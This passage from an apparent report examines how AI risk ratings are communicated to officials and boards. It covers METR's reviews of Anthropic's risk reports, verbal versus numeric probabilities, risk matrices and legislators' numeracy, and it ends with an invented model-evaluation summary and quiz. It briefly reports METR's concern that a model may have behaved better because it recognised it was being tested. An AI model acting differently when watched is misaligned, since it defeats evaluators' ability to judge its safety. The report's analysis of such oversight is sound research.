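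This may sound like a change of tone with no change in the risk, but greater doubt about a safety argument should usually raise the probability. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% if her argument is sound and 3% if it is not. If she is certain that it is sound, the overall chance is 0.1%. If an incident leaves her only 90% sure, it becomes:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.39%

The risk has almost quadrupled, although every step of the argument still supports 0.1%. So Anthropic's move to "low" may have been more than a precaution. With numbers, readers could have judged the size of the move.

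February's "very low" and August's "low" also cover somewhat different categories of risk. The February category included innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes situations, but thezvi says the August version excludes honest mistakes. In August, Anthropic also defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm, which depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability, so someone who reads "low" as a probability is slightly misreading it.

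### METR's reviews of the ratings

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon chart, reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report with access to the redacted passages. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. Its main concern was that the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

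METR was more critical of the case for the "very low" rating for automated research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, agrees with the rating but finds Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. The rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

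An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would both have ticked that answer. Even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey could not have supported a rating of "very low". Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR suggested adding a "<1% chance" option, which it considered closer to "very low", or letting people enter any percentage.

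METR based its conclusion partly on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. An official who heard only that an independent reviewer agreed with "very low" would not know how much the reviewer relied on that evidence. METR did not put a number on its conclusion either, so it and Anthropic could agree on the phrase while having quite different probabilities in mind. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, although it made no redactions.

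### Whether to use words or numbers

The best argument for rating risk in words is that nobody has a sound basis for a number. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so a figure such as 0.3% would only look like a measurement, and people might quote it for years without its caveats.

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score each of its training environments from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or similar goals. Excluding a few environments where the scoring failed, none scored above 18. It is unclear what a reader should conclude from a score of 18, which looks exact but does not mean an 18% chance.

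The case for numbers starts from what Budescu calls an "illusion of communication", in which writer and reader both believe they have understood each other. Numbers also make it possible to check whether the parts of an argument support its conclusion. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report claims that one severe form of misalignment is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, its catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. On the US intelligence scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. If "somewhat likely" means the same as "likely", the chance that mitigation fails is 20–45%. Multiplying the two gives:

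Lowest: 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%

Highest: 0.20 × 0.45 = 9%

Few people would call a 9% chance of catastrophe very low. Anthropic presumably means a far smaller probability by "very unlikely", and it has other reasons to expect little harm. But readers cannot do the calculation without knowing what probability it means.

Verbal ratings are also hard to prove wrong. An assessor who called a risk "very low" but "not negligible" could claim to be right whether or not a catastrophe happened. A probability of 0.1% is not much easier to test. Numbers help more with the intermediate predictions that support a rating, such as whether a model will be able to replace a junior researcher within three months, because there can be many of these predictions and each can soon be checked.

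Professionals who dislike numbers may get used to them. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, where the analyst Barnes promoted phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)" from 2004 to 2011. His colleagues resisted at first, particularly when he used percentages, because they might seem to come from a scientific calculation. Barnes reported that his colleagues got used to the numbers and that the unit paid more attention to its judgements of probability. This is only mild evidence because he was assessing his own project.

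False precision is a good reason to avoid a single figure but a weaker reason to avoid a range. An assessor who can only place a risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 can give that range, whereas "very low" would hide the uncertainty. In the experiments on official statistics described earlier, numeric ranges reduced trust only slightly or not at all. A phrase with a range beside it therefore seems better than a phrase alone. Budescu recommends this for the IPCC, and would let authors narrow the standard range when they have good evidence.

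### Adding the strength of knowledge

A range still doesn't show what the estimate is based on. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and someone who knows nothing about two boxers may also give each a 50% chance of winning. Almost no new information would change the first judgement, but a minute of research could completely change the second.

Some risk researchers, notably Terje Aven, therefore recommend giving a probability together with a statement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. Knowledge counts as weak when the data are scarce or unreliable, the assessment depends on crude assumptions, experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. The IPCC similarly reports its confidence in a finding separately from the likelihood of an event.

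METR's review of the automated research rating comes close to this approach. It gives separate verdicts on whether METR agrees with a claim and on how rigorous Anthropic's analysis is. For the claim that the risk was very low, the verdicts were "Agree" and "Significant issue(s)". An AI developer could combine a range with a statement of this kind:

> *Illustration:* We estimate a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200 that this model will cause a catastrophe through automated research in the next year. Our knowledge is weak because it depends mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

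The August change would have been much clearer in this form, because Anthropic could have said whether its estimate had risen, its knowledge had weakened, or both.

Directors can often delay a release or pay for more tests, so it helps them to know when the assessor's knowledge is weak, because more tests could then change the estimate a lot. The label adds little when a single decision cannot wait, because the probability should already reflect everything the assessor knows. If she has doubts about her argument, she should raise the estimate, as in the calculation of 0.39% above. "Weak" and "strong" are also vague words, and some readers may confuse weak knowledge with low risk, so the assessor should give the reason for the label, as the illustration does.

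### When a risk matrix helps

The European code of practice also allows AI developers to report their estimates in a risk matrix, a grid that plots likelihood against impact. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested the format in two experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. Their grid used the likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats to the country. The bands were below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%.

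In the first experiment, 1,426 people read about imaginary flood risks in a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph. They then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. People who saw the standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and those who read the paragraph averaged 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the paragraph, with an average of just 7.8.

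The text may have done well because people saw only one or two risks at a time. A grid is probably more useful when a board has to compare twenty risks.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, found a much larger effect from the labels on the axes. Each level was five times as high as the one before, and the instructions explained this to everyone. Some people saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. People who saw the 1 to 5 labels averaged 7.6 out of 18 on the comparison questions, and those who saw the 1 to 625 labels averaged 10.4. The improvement remained when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions that people could answer by reading the 1 to 625 labels directly. Those labels made people very slightly worse at simple questions, such as what the likelihood of a risk was.

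Ordinary labels make every step look the same size. On the UK scale, cutting a likelihood from 25% to 5% removes 20 percentage points, while cutting it from 1% to 0.2% removes 0.8. With labels from 1 to 5, both look like a reduction of one level.

The mistake can grow when an organisation multiplies the two levels into a risk score, as many do. A risk at likelihood 5 and impact 1 scores 5, and a risk at level 3 on both axes scores 9, so the second seems almost twice as serious. With the fivefold steps, the two are equal:

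Likelihood 5, impact 1: 625 × 1 = 625

Likelihood 3, impact 3: 25 × 25 = 625

The researchers also varied where they put the definitions of the levels. With the 1–625 labels and the definitions in a separate key, people who read text averaged 10.9, as high as with almost any version of the matrix. When the definitions were part of the sentences, the average fell to 9.2. This is consistent with Wintle and colleagues' finding that a range in brackets helps, because they added one short range to a sentence, while these sentences had to explain both likelihood and impact. For one or two risks, a short paragraph with a clear key seems to work about as well as a grid.

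Even with good labels, the UK's bands would work poorly for AI catastrophes. A 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in 10 million chance both fall in the bottom row, although the first is 10,000 times as likely. Both risks would probably also fall in the column for the worst impacts, so they would share a cell. A developer could reduce the first risk a thousandfold and it would stay in the same cell.

### Colour

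Many matrices colour their cells, often from green for acceptable risks to red for serious ones. The experiments with 2,699 people did not test colour, but a research poster by Sutherland and Protopopescu, *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, summarises separate studies that did. People in those studies were biased towards choices that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias.

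Suppose the boundary between yellow and orange is at a 25% probability. One safeguard would cut the chance of a serious data leak from 26% to 24%, moving its rating from orange to yellow. Another, at the same cost, would cut the chance of an equally serious leak from 24% to 6%, but its rating would stay yellow. The second safeguard removes nine times as much risk, but a board that follows the colours would choose the first.

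The poster does not explain why numerate people were more affected. They may put more effort into comparing the options, and a change of colour gives them an easy comparison, much as the 5-cent loss did in the experiment with bets. Fuzzy-trace theory suggests that people may also read a colour as a category, such as "safe" or "dangerous", but this alone would not explain why numeracy made the bias stronger. The link with numeracy needs confirmation because the poster gives no sample sizes and the work was still under review.

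Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend avoiding colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. A developer also sets the boundaries between colours, so it could change a risk from orange to yellow by moving a boundary.

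## What is known about regulators, legislators and board members

Politicians and officials are hard to recruit, so researchers have tested far fewer of them than of students, patients or online volunteers. The main studies cover British members of Parliament, Danish city councillors and aid agency staff. Company directors have mostly answered surveys about how well they know AI, and these surveys don't measure how well they understand percentages.

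### British MPs and the coin question

In late 2011, the pollster Ipsos MORI asked 97 MPs for the probability of getting two heads from two spins of a coin. The spins are independent, so the answer is 50% × 50% = 25%. A decade later, the Royal Statistical Society, Britain's professional body for statisticians, had the pollster Savanta ComRes ask 101 MPs almost the same question. Another pollster, Opinium, asked it of 2,001 UK adults.

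Masters calculated 95% intervals for the Royal Statistical Society, covering the MPs' results in *Behind the numbers* and the public's results in a companion article. The share of MPs who answered 50% comes from the Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*.

| Group | People | Answered 25% (correct) | 95% interval | Answered 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPs, 2011 | 97 | 40% | 30% to 51% | 45% |
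| MPs, 2021–22 | 101 | 52% | 41% to 61% | 32% |
| UK adults, 2021 | 2,001 | 25% | 23% to 27% | 40% |

MPs clearly did better than the public. It is less certain that they improved over the decade, because the interval for the 12-point rise runs from −1 to 24 points. Masters considers a real improvement likely. But the interval covers only sampling error, not the effect of changes to the survey. The later question specified a "fair" coin, and MPs answered it online instead of with an interviewer, so they could have looked up the answer or asked an assistant. Savanta's *Poll of MPs on statistical skills* (2022) describes the sample as representative by party and region, but MPs who dislike arithmetic may have been less willing to take part.

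The Society also reported that longer-serving MPs did better. Among those first elected between 2001 and 2009, 68% were right, compared with 38% of those elected in 2019. If each group had about 25 members, that 30-point gap would have a margin of error of about 26 points. The Society compared parties and regions as well, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will show a large gap by chance.

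One coin question reveals little about any individual. It tests a single rule, and a wrong answer doesn't identify the mistake. An MP who said 50% may have been thinking of one toss, or may have reasoned that two heads either come up or don't. A correct answer doesn't show that an MP could interpret a confidence interval. Masters acknowledges that statistical literacy is hard to measure with a few short questions.

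In a second question, respondents had to find the mean and the mode (the most common value) of five die rolls (1, 3, 4, 1 and 6). Among MPs, 64% got the mean right and 63% got the mode right. About a quarter of the public gave the right answers.

### The question about a false positive rate

The third question is the most relevant to AI evaluations. Respondents had to imagine that they had tested positive for a virus, using a test that wrongly gives a positive result to 1 in 1,000 people who do not have it. They then chose the probability that they had the virus from 99.9%, 99%, 1%, 0.01%, "not enough information to know" or "don't know".

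The correct answer is that there is not enough information, because the question leaves out the base rate and the detection rate. Only 16% of MPs chose this answer, about the same as the public's 15% and the 17% expected from picking one of the six options at random. MPs had done better than the public on the coin and die questions, but that advantage disappeared here, even though they answered during the pandemic, when many people were testing themselves regularly.

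The result may understate MPs' ability. People taking a survey expect a question to have a numerical answer, and an MP with a briefing paper and more time might have noticed that information was missing. But a briefing paper that gives only a false positive rate omits the same information, and it has no list of options to remind the reader that the answer might be unknowable.

### Politicians and unwelcome data

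Politicians have usually taken a public position on a subject before they read figures about it. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) tested how this affects the way they interpret the figures. They invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors, and 954 took part. Two years later they gave the same experiments to 1,006 members of the public.

The councillors saw an invented table about two schools. One had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the other had 47 and 9. The second school did better, with 84% of parents satisfied against 77%, but denominator neglect would make the first look better. Some councillors saw the labels "School A" and "School B", while others saw "public school" and "private school". Danish councils often argue about whether to use private providers, and the survey had already asked each councillor for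 their opinion on this. A parallel experiment used figures about road maintenance.

With neutral labels, 73% to 77% of councillors chose the better provider, and their opinions made no difference. With the political labels, accuracy rose to between 84% and 98% among councillors whose opinions the data most strongly supported, and fell to between 38% and 61% among those whose opinions the data most strongly contradicted. Opinions had a similar effect on the public, so holding office didn't protect people from this bias or clearly make it worse.

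Councillors might reasonably have used what they already knew about schools, which could explain part of the result. Baekgaard and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because respondents were told to judge from the information in the table. The figures were also fictitious and the councillors had nothing to lose by answering wrongly, so they might have been more careful with a real decision about a contract.

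A third experiment tested whether more evidence would improve councillors' accuracy. Councillors saw results for one, three or five kinds of medical rehabilitation, and the same provider did better on all of them. When the private provider was better, the gap in accuracy between councillors at the two ends of the political scale grew from 28 percentage points with one set of results to 50 with five. The gap grew mostly because councillors who liked the conclusion became more accurate, while those who disliked it hardly changed. The pattern was similar but not statistically significant when the public provider was better. Extra evidence did not have this effect on members of the public.

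These experiments measured opinions but not numeracy, so they can't settle the dispute over motivated numeracy. They do suggest that adding benchmark results to a report may not persuade a legislator who has already made up her mind about AI companies.

### Officials who advise others

Ministers and senior officials often rely on other people's summaries, so it also matters how well their advisers read data. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DfID), then the UK's aid ministry.

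Each person read a table of counts like the one about gun control described earlier. When it was about a skin cream, 65% interpreted it correctly. When the same numbers were about whether a higher minimum wage raised the incomes of the poor, only 45% did. That is worse than guessing, because with these numbers the obvious shortcuts give the wrong answer.

Banuri and colleagues' data only partly support their view that ideology caused the drop. The overall drop was 20 percentage points, but staff with extreme views on inequality were only 6 or 7 points less likely than neutral colleagues to read an unwelcome result correctly. Some of the drop may have occurred because the minimum wage scenario, which described an economic reform with several side conditions, was harder to follow.

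The same staff considered a version of the earlier problem about 600 lives, this time with a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. When the options described people saved, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% when they described deaths. In the original experiment, with students, the figures were 28% and 78%. The version about lives saved did not state that everyone else would die, so some of the difference may be reasonable. Even so, professional experience seems to have given these officials little protection against framing.

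Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied whether officials give more weight to precise results than to imprecise ones. Suppose an official expects an AI model to complete 30% of a set of hacking tasks, with an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 10 percentage points. A test then gives a result of 50%. Under Bayes' rule, if both uncertainties follow a bell curve, she should move towards the new result by this fraction of the distance:

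(her uncertainty)² / ((her uncertainty)² + (the test's standard error)²)

If the test's standard error is also 10 points, the fraction is 100/200, so she should move halfway, to 40%. If the standard error is 30 points, the fraction is 100/1,000, and she should move only to 32%.

The experiment applied this reasoning to aid programmes. About 400 policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers took part, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops or offices. They assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects on school enrolment, saw new results with narrow or wide confidence intervals, and then revised their probabilities.

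People distinguished too little between narrow and wide intervals, and they adjusted their estimates more when results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. The researchers calculated that after six studies, a typical participant would put the effect at 4.5 percentage points when the evidence justified 4.1, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. The evidence that this group neglected intervals was fairly weak, as the effect was statistically significant in only one of the three main analyses.

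Participants did take some account of precision. They also divided real money between two kinds of programme and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less of the money and research 5.7 points more. Participants took more account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of equivalent intervals.

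Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these biases among policymakers, agency staff, researchers and a lay sample recruited online, although the groups may have been too small to reveal one. But policymakers started out expecting larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes.

### What surveys of company boards measure

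No published study seems to have given company directors a numeracy test. The available surveys mostly measure familiarity with AI, based on directors' biographies or on ratings by directors and executives. According to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), 2.7% of S&P 500 directors disclosed AI expertise in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021, while 51% disclosed expertise in technology generally.

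Other counts are much higher. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* reports that 68% of S&P 500 companies have at least one non-executive director with AI skills, based on data from the governance firm ISS. *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*, an earlier ISS analysis by Nikitas, put the share of companies with at least one such director at 13%.

The figures differ partly because 2.7% is a share of directors and the other two are shares of companies. But if the 2.7% were spread at random over boards of eleven people, only about 26% of boards would have at least one expert (1 − 0.973^11), so the 68% figure must use a looser definition of AI skills. Corporate Compliance Insights' *News Roundup August 1 2025* (2025) describes a review by the consultancy EY, which found that the AI experience in directors' biographies varied significantly.

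Directors tend to rate their own knowledge of AI more highly than chief executives rate it. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) surveyed 274 directors and 351 chief executives. Three-quarters of the directors thought they understood AI at least as well as their peers. More than a third of the chief executives said their boards overestimated AI's ability to replace human capabilities, and nearly 40% said their boards lacked an informed view of how AI is changing growth strategy.

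This is weak evidence that directors are overconfident. "As well as my peers" is a modest claim, and the two groups rated different things. Chief executives may also have their own reasons for thinking that the boards that supervise them are badly informed. When the Conference Board asked 130 executives a more direct question, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI, 51% called it moderately fluent, and 25% said it had low or no fluency.

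One of BCG's own findings shows why directors need to check how many people a result is based on. The consultancy reports that less confident directors were more likely to think their company was moving too slowly, and in a heading it attributes this fear of missing out to limited understanding of AI. The accompanying chart covers directors who were "uncertain" of their AI knowledge. Only 2% of the 274 directors gave that answer, so the chart appears to describe about five people.

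Consultancies also sell advice to boards, which gives them an interest in finding gaps. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) is more informative about what boards look for. Of the roughly 600 directors of US public companies surveyed, only 27% rated specialist expertise, such as in AI or cybersecurity, as very important in their next recruit, while 81% rated fit with the board's culture as very important.

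Even an accurate measure of AI expertise would be a poor substitute for a numeracy test. A director who used to run a software company may know how language models work and still misread a false positive rate. A retired actuary on the audit committee could probably explain that rate to the other members, even if they have never used a chatbot themselves.

The nearest evidence on how executives judge probabilities concerns chief financial officers. *Managerial Recalibrations*, by Boutros, Graham and Harvey, describes earlier research in which these executives forecast stock market returns and gave confidence intervals that were far too narrow. Making forecasts is a different skill from reading someone else's, but the finding suggests that working with figures every day does not prevent overconfidence.

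### Whether advisers and committees make up the difference

A minister can rely on staff to calculate a positive predictive value. The best evidence for this comes from the aid agencies, where people with economics degrees read both tables more accurately than their colleagues. Talking to someone else may also help. Banuri and colleagues gave their problems to 81 DfID economists at a retreat, first individually and then in pairs. Discussion raised accuracy on the minimum wage table by 12%. According to a World Bank brief, it also eliminated the sunk cost bias, the tendency to continue a project because of what it has already cost.

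Framing affected the pairs as much as it had affected the individuals. Banuri and colleagues suggest that discussion helps when a correct answer is easy to recognise once explained. A choice between a certain outcome and a gamble has no such answer. The improvement on the table problem might also have come from practice, because everyone was seeing it for the second time.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They note that executives who may have limited technical background will decide whether to deploy such systems. That part of the safety case had seven components, and 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). An executive who saw seven claims, each with 95% confidence, might assume that the whole argument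 was about 95% secure. If the claims are independent and all of them have to hold, the figure is about 70%. An adviser can easily do that multiplication for her, but it won't show whether the 95% figures were sound.

Advisers are less able to correct errors they share. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often lack time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like those in their experiment, who gave too little weight to confidence intervals. Advisers also cannot help a reader who is confident in a wrong answer and never asks them.

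Public scrutiny may not correct politicians either. In a further experiment, Danish councillors' opinions influenced their answers more when they had to justify their reading of a table to an imagined opponent, although the same demand seemed to reduce the bias among ordinary citizens. The membership of a group matters too. Banuri and colleagues cite research showing that American judges vote more ideologically when they sit with colleagues of similar politics. Voting on a case is very different from reading an error rate, but the finding is a reason to include someone on a committee who is likely to disagree.

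Nearly half of the boards of Fortune 100 companies have assigned oversight of AI to a committee, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026). This is much rarer among smaller companies. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* found that only 245 of 3,048 US companies (8%) disclosed any board-level oversight of AI. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* cites a National Association of Corporate Directors report in which 17% had an AI education plan for directors.

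A committee's existence doesn't show that its members can understand the results they receive. MSCI Institute's *Enhancing AI Governance* warns that even specialist directors can weaken a board's collective oversight if the board does not integrate them well. This could happen if the other directors stopped asking questions, which would leave nobody to check a machine learning specialist who is overconfident about an interval.

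A competent adviser probably prevents many calculation mistakes if someone asks for the calculation. There is much less reason to expect an adviser to remove the effects of framing or a strong prior opinion.

### What researchers have not tested

There seems to be almost no research on how officials read AI evaluations, apart from interviews with policy staff about a reporting format called Evaluation Cards. Of the people studied, the aid agency staff are most like the officials who would handle a Model Report, but they read about enrolment rates and minimum wages rather than AI. The experiments on intelligence forecasts described earlier used students and members of the public, not the ministers and generals who receive such forecasts.

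The studies of councillors and MPs also tested people alone, without colleagues or papers to consult. A director normally receives a report days before the meeting, can question the staff who wrote it, and then discusses it with ten other people. These steps might correct most of the errors a survey would detect, or the discussion might spread one confident director's misreading to the whole board. To find out, researchers would have to give similar boards the same evaluation, provide only some of them with an independent statistician, and question each director separately before and after the discussion.

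## How to test whether a reader has understood

To test whether a director has understood an evaluation, a researcher has to ask questions that the director is unlikely to answer correctly without understanding it. Asking the director to repeat a figure is not enough. *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information* reports interviews with people who had just seen an estimate of their own risk. One 45-year-old woman remembered "5%", but when she tried to explain it she came up with "5 out of 7", which she realised made no sense.

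### What a test can measure

Suppose a summary states that, in a test, a new filter let through 10% of dangerous requests and the old one let through 15%. A researcher could ask a reader at least five kinds of question about the summary.

| Measure | Question | What the answer does not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What share of dangerous requests got past the new filter? | Whether the reader knows what 10% means |
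| Gist | Which filter did better? | Whether she knows by how much |
| Inference | If criminals send 2,000 such requests, about how many will get past the new filter? | Whether she would have thought to work this out herself |
| Decision | Would you approve a release with this filter? | Whether her understanding or her values determined the answer |
| Confidence | How sure are you of your last answer? | Whether that answer is right |

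Gist questions and verbatim questions can give quite different results. In *The Lure of Beauty*, Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023) gave 160 Spanish students information about three painkillers. Gist questions asked things like which drug caused side effects least often, and verbatim questions asked for exact numbers of patients. The students answered once while looking at the information and again from memory about two hours later. Among those who had no choice of format, gist scores fell from 86% to 74% and verbatim scores from 76% to 48%. Guessing may explain part of the difference, because a student who remembered nothing could still pick the right painkiller about a third of the time.

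The psychologist Neil Weinstein published an article in 1999 on how to measure whether people understand a risk, using smoking as his example. His later testimony for the US government against tobacco companies, *Written Direct Examination of Neil Weinstein, Ph.D*, lists four things a person needs to know: what harm might occur, how likely it is, how much her own risk differs from other people's, and how hard the harm is to avoid. For a director, the last two might mean how her company's use of a model differs from the test conditions, and what it would cost to add a safeguard. A test with only questions about percentages would miss most of these.

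Weinstein argues that no single question can test even whether people understand how likely a harm is, because they think about likelihood in several ways. They may compare one danger with another, compare themselves with their peers, or judge a risk to be large or small. He would give little weight to whether they can recite scientists' figures.

He also prefers unprompted questions. When interviewers in one survey asked which illnesses smoking can cause, the average person named only two, and 21% mentioned heart disease. Most people agree that smoking causes heart disease when asked directly, but the question may have reminded them. Unprompted recall is a sensible test for smokers, who rely on memory when they decide whether to smoke. It would also suit a minister who has to answer questions in parliament from memory, but it is too strict for a director who votes with the report in front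 of her.

Decisions are the hardest measure to interpret because they also depend on the reader's values. In *Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages*, Weinstein and Sandman (1993) suggest addressing this by checking whether people who face a higher dose of a hazard see the risk as greater or are more willing to act. A researcher could give half the readers a summary in which 10% of dangerous requests got through and the other half an otherwise identical summary with 1%. If both groups were equally willing to approve the release, the figure probably had no influence on them, but the researcher still wouldn't know whether they had misunderstood it, distrusted it or thought it irrelevant.

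A researcher can separate misunderstanding from distrust by asking what rate the testers measured and then what the reader thinks the true rate is. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, a systematic review, concludes that people who understand and remember their estimated cancer risk often do not believe it applies to them. A researcher who asked only for their own estimate would wrongly count them as having misunderstood.

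### Why readers' own ratings are not enough

The easiest test is to ask people whether they understood, but their answers may not match their performance. In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025) studied an online tool that predicts a couple's chance of having a baby over up to six cycles of fertility treatment. Participants rated how well they understood the tool and then answered questions about its graph. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.86 and the average score was 0.76. People who gave higher ratings tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.4.

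Only 11 people took part in this comparison, so the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.3. The gap between 0.86 and 0.76 is also hard to interpret, because "yes", "partially" and "no" do not correspond to particular shares of correct answers. The ratings correlated much more strongly (0.75) with how much people trusted the tool, which suggests that people may partly have been reporting their trust when they said they understood.

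Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, found the opposite tendency with a display of diabetes risk. Participants rated their understanding of each part from 1 to 5, and the researchers then scored their actual understanding from interviews. Six of the nine participants underrated their understanding of the main display, and eight underrated their understanding of the controls for changing age, weight and smoking. One participant greatly overrated their understanding of both. The researchers recruited through personal connections, and most participants had a scientific or technical background, so other readers may be less likely to underrate their understanding.

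The two studies are too small to establish whether people usually overrate or underrate their understanding, but they show why a researcher should measure both understanding and confidence. Confidence is more useful to measure by asking readers, after each answer, to state the chance that it is correct, because the result can be compared directly with the share of answers they get right. If a group is right on only half of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, it is overconfident.

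### A model test: do people understand a fairness rule?

The best-developed test of comprehension comes from a neighbouring field, algorithmic fairness. Computer scientists have written mathematical rules for deciding whether an algorithm treats groups fairly, and some of these rules compare error rates. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, built a nine-question test of whether the public understands the rules.

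Their first study, with 147 people in the United States, used the simplest rule. In its hiring version, women's share of the job offers must equal their share of the applicants. In one question, 10 of 100 male applicants received offers, and participants had to work out how many of the 200 female applicants must receive one. The answer is 20. Someone who says 10 has probably matched the counts instead of the proportions. In other questions, people judged whether the rule always allows a manager to hire only the best applicants (it does not), or looked at pictures of hiring decisions and said whether each one obeyed the rule.

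Saha and colleagues found that the test's internal consistency was 0.71, just above the usual minimum of 0.7. They also asked people to explain the rule in their own words. Those who explained it correctly averaged 7.7 out of 9 on the test, and those who explained it wrongly averaged 4.2. Guessing every answer would give an average of 4, because two of the questions had four options and seven had two.

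In pilot interviews, some people answered from their own idea of fairness instead of the rule, so the final survey asked people what they had relied on. Those who said they used only the rule averaged 7.1, while those who said they relied at least partly on their own ideas averaged less than 5. A test on AI evaluations needs a similar question, because a director who distrusts the developer may answer with her own estimate.

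The second study randomly assigned each of 349 people to one of four rules. The test worked less well this time, with an internal consistency of only 0.38 across all nine questions. For each rule separately, the researchers dropped questions that did not fit with the rest, which left between four and eight. The average score on the remaining questions was 53%, when guessing would give roughly 40%. Choosing questions after seeing the answers tends to make a test look more consistent than it would be with new people. Because the researchers chose separately for each rule, people with different rules were also scored on partly different sets of questions.

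People without a high school diploma scored about 14 percentage points lower than people with at least a bachelor's degree. People who saw a rule about false negatives scored 11 points lower than those who saw the simplest rule. The false-negative rule required a company to reject equal shares of qualified men and qualified women, and several participants could not see why a company would reject qualified people. Part of the 11-point gap may come from differences in the questions, since guessing would give 38% on the false-negative version and 43% on the simplest one. But it is plausible that the rule is also harder to understand, and a safety filter's miss rate has the same awkward form, since it is the share of dangerous requests that the filter fails to catch.

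People's ratings of their own understanding correlated moderately with their scores in the first study (0.39) but not in the second. People who called themselves more expert in machine learning did no better in either study.

In both studies, people who understood the rule better tended to like it less. In the first, people who disagreed with the rule scored an average of 7.0 out of 9 on comprehension, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. In the second, the correlation was 0.11, which explains about 1% of the variation. Understanding a rule may reveal its drawbacks, or people who dislike a rule may read it more carefully. Either way, approval of a safety standard is poor evidence that people understand it.

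### A six-question test for an AI evaluation

The following invented summary contains the kinds of figure that readers most often get wrong.

> *Illustration:* **Model K: summary of safety tests.** In hacking tests, the model completed 90 of 150 tasks (60%, 95% confidence interval 52% to 68%). The misuse filter flagged 90% of dangerous requests and 2% of harmless ones. We estimate that 1 in 1,000 customer requests is dangerous. In accident tests covering 600 office tasks, the model never deleted a file without permission. Overall, the chance that someone uses the model to cause serious harm in the next year is low (0.1% to 1%).

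Readers keep the summary in front of them so that the questions test comprehension rather than memory. Each question has four options, which the researcher should put in random order.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answers and the likely error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the 60% a share of? | The tasks in this test | *Companies the model could break into*: treats test tasks as real targets. *Criminals who would succeed with its help*: counts people instead of tasks. *The part of each task it finished*: assumes partial credit |
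| 2. What does the range of 52% to 68% allow for? | The luck of which tasks were in the test | *Real networks being harder or easier*: thinks the range covers every source of error. *Some tasks being harder than others*: confuses variation between tasks with uncertainty about the average. *The lowest and highest scores possible*: takes the ends for firm limits |
| 3. Of 100 dangerous requests, about how many does the filter miss? | 10 | *2*: uses the false positive rate. *90*: gives the number caught. *It depends how common such requests are*: brings in the base rate where it is not needed |
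| 4. Of 100 customer requests that the filter flags, about how many are dangerous? | 4 | *90*: swaps the detection rate for the positive predictive value. *98*: thinks 2% of flags are wrong. *Fewer than 1*: gives the base rate and ignores the flag |
| 5. The model will do a million similar office tasks. What do the 600 tasks show? | It could still delete files thousands of times | *It will delete none*: takes zero failures as proof of safety. *It will delete about 1,700*: assumes that the next task would have failed. *Nothing at all*: dismisses useful evidence |
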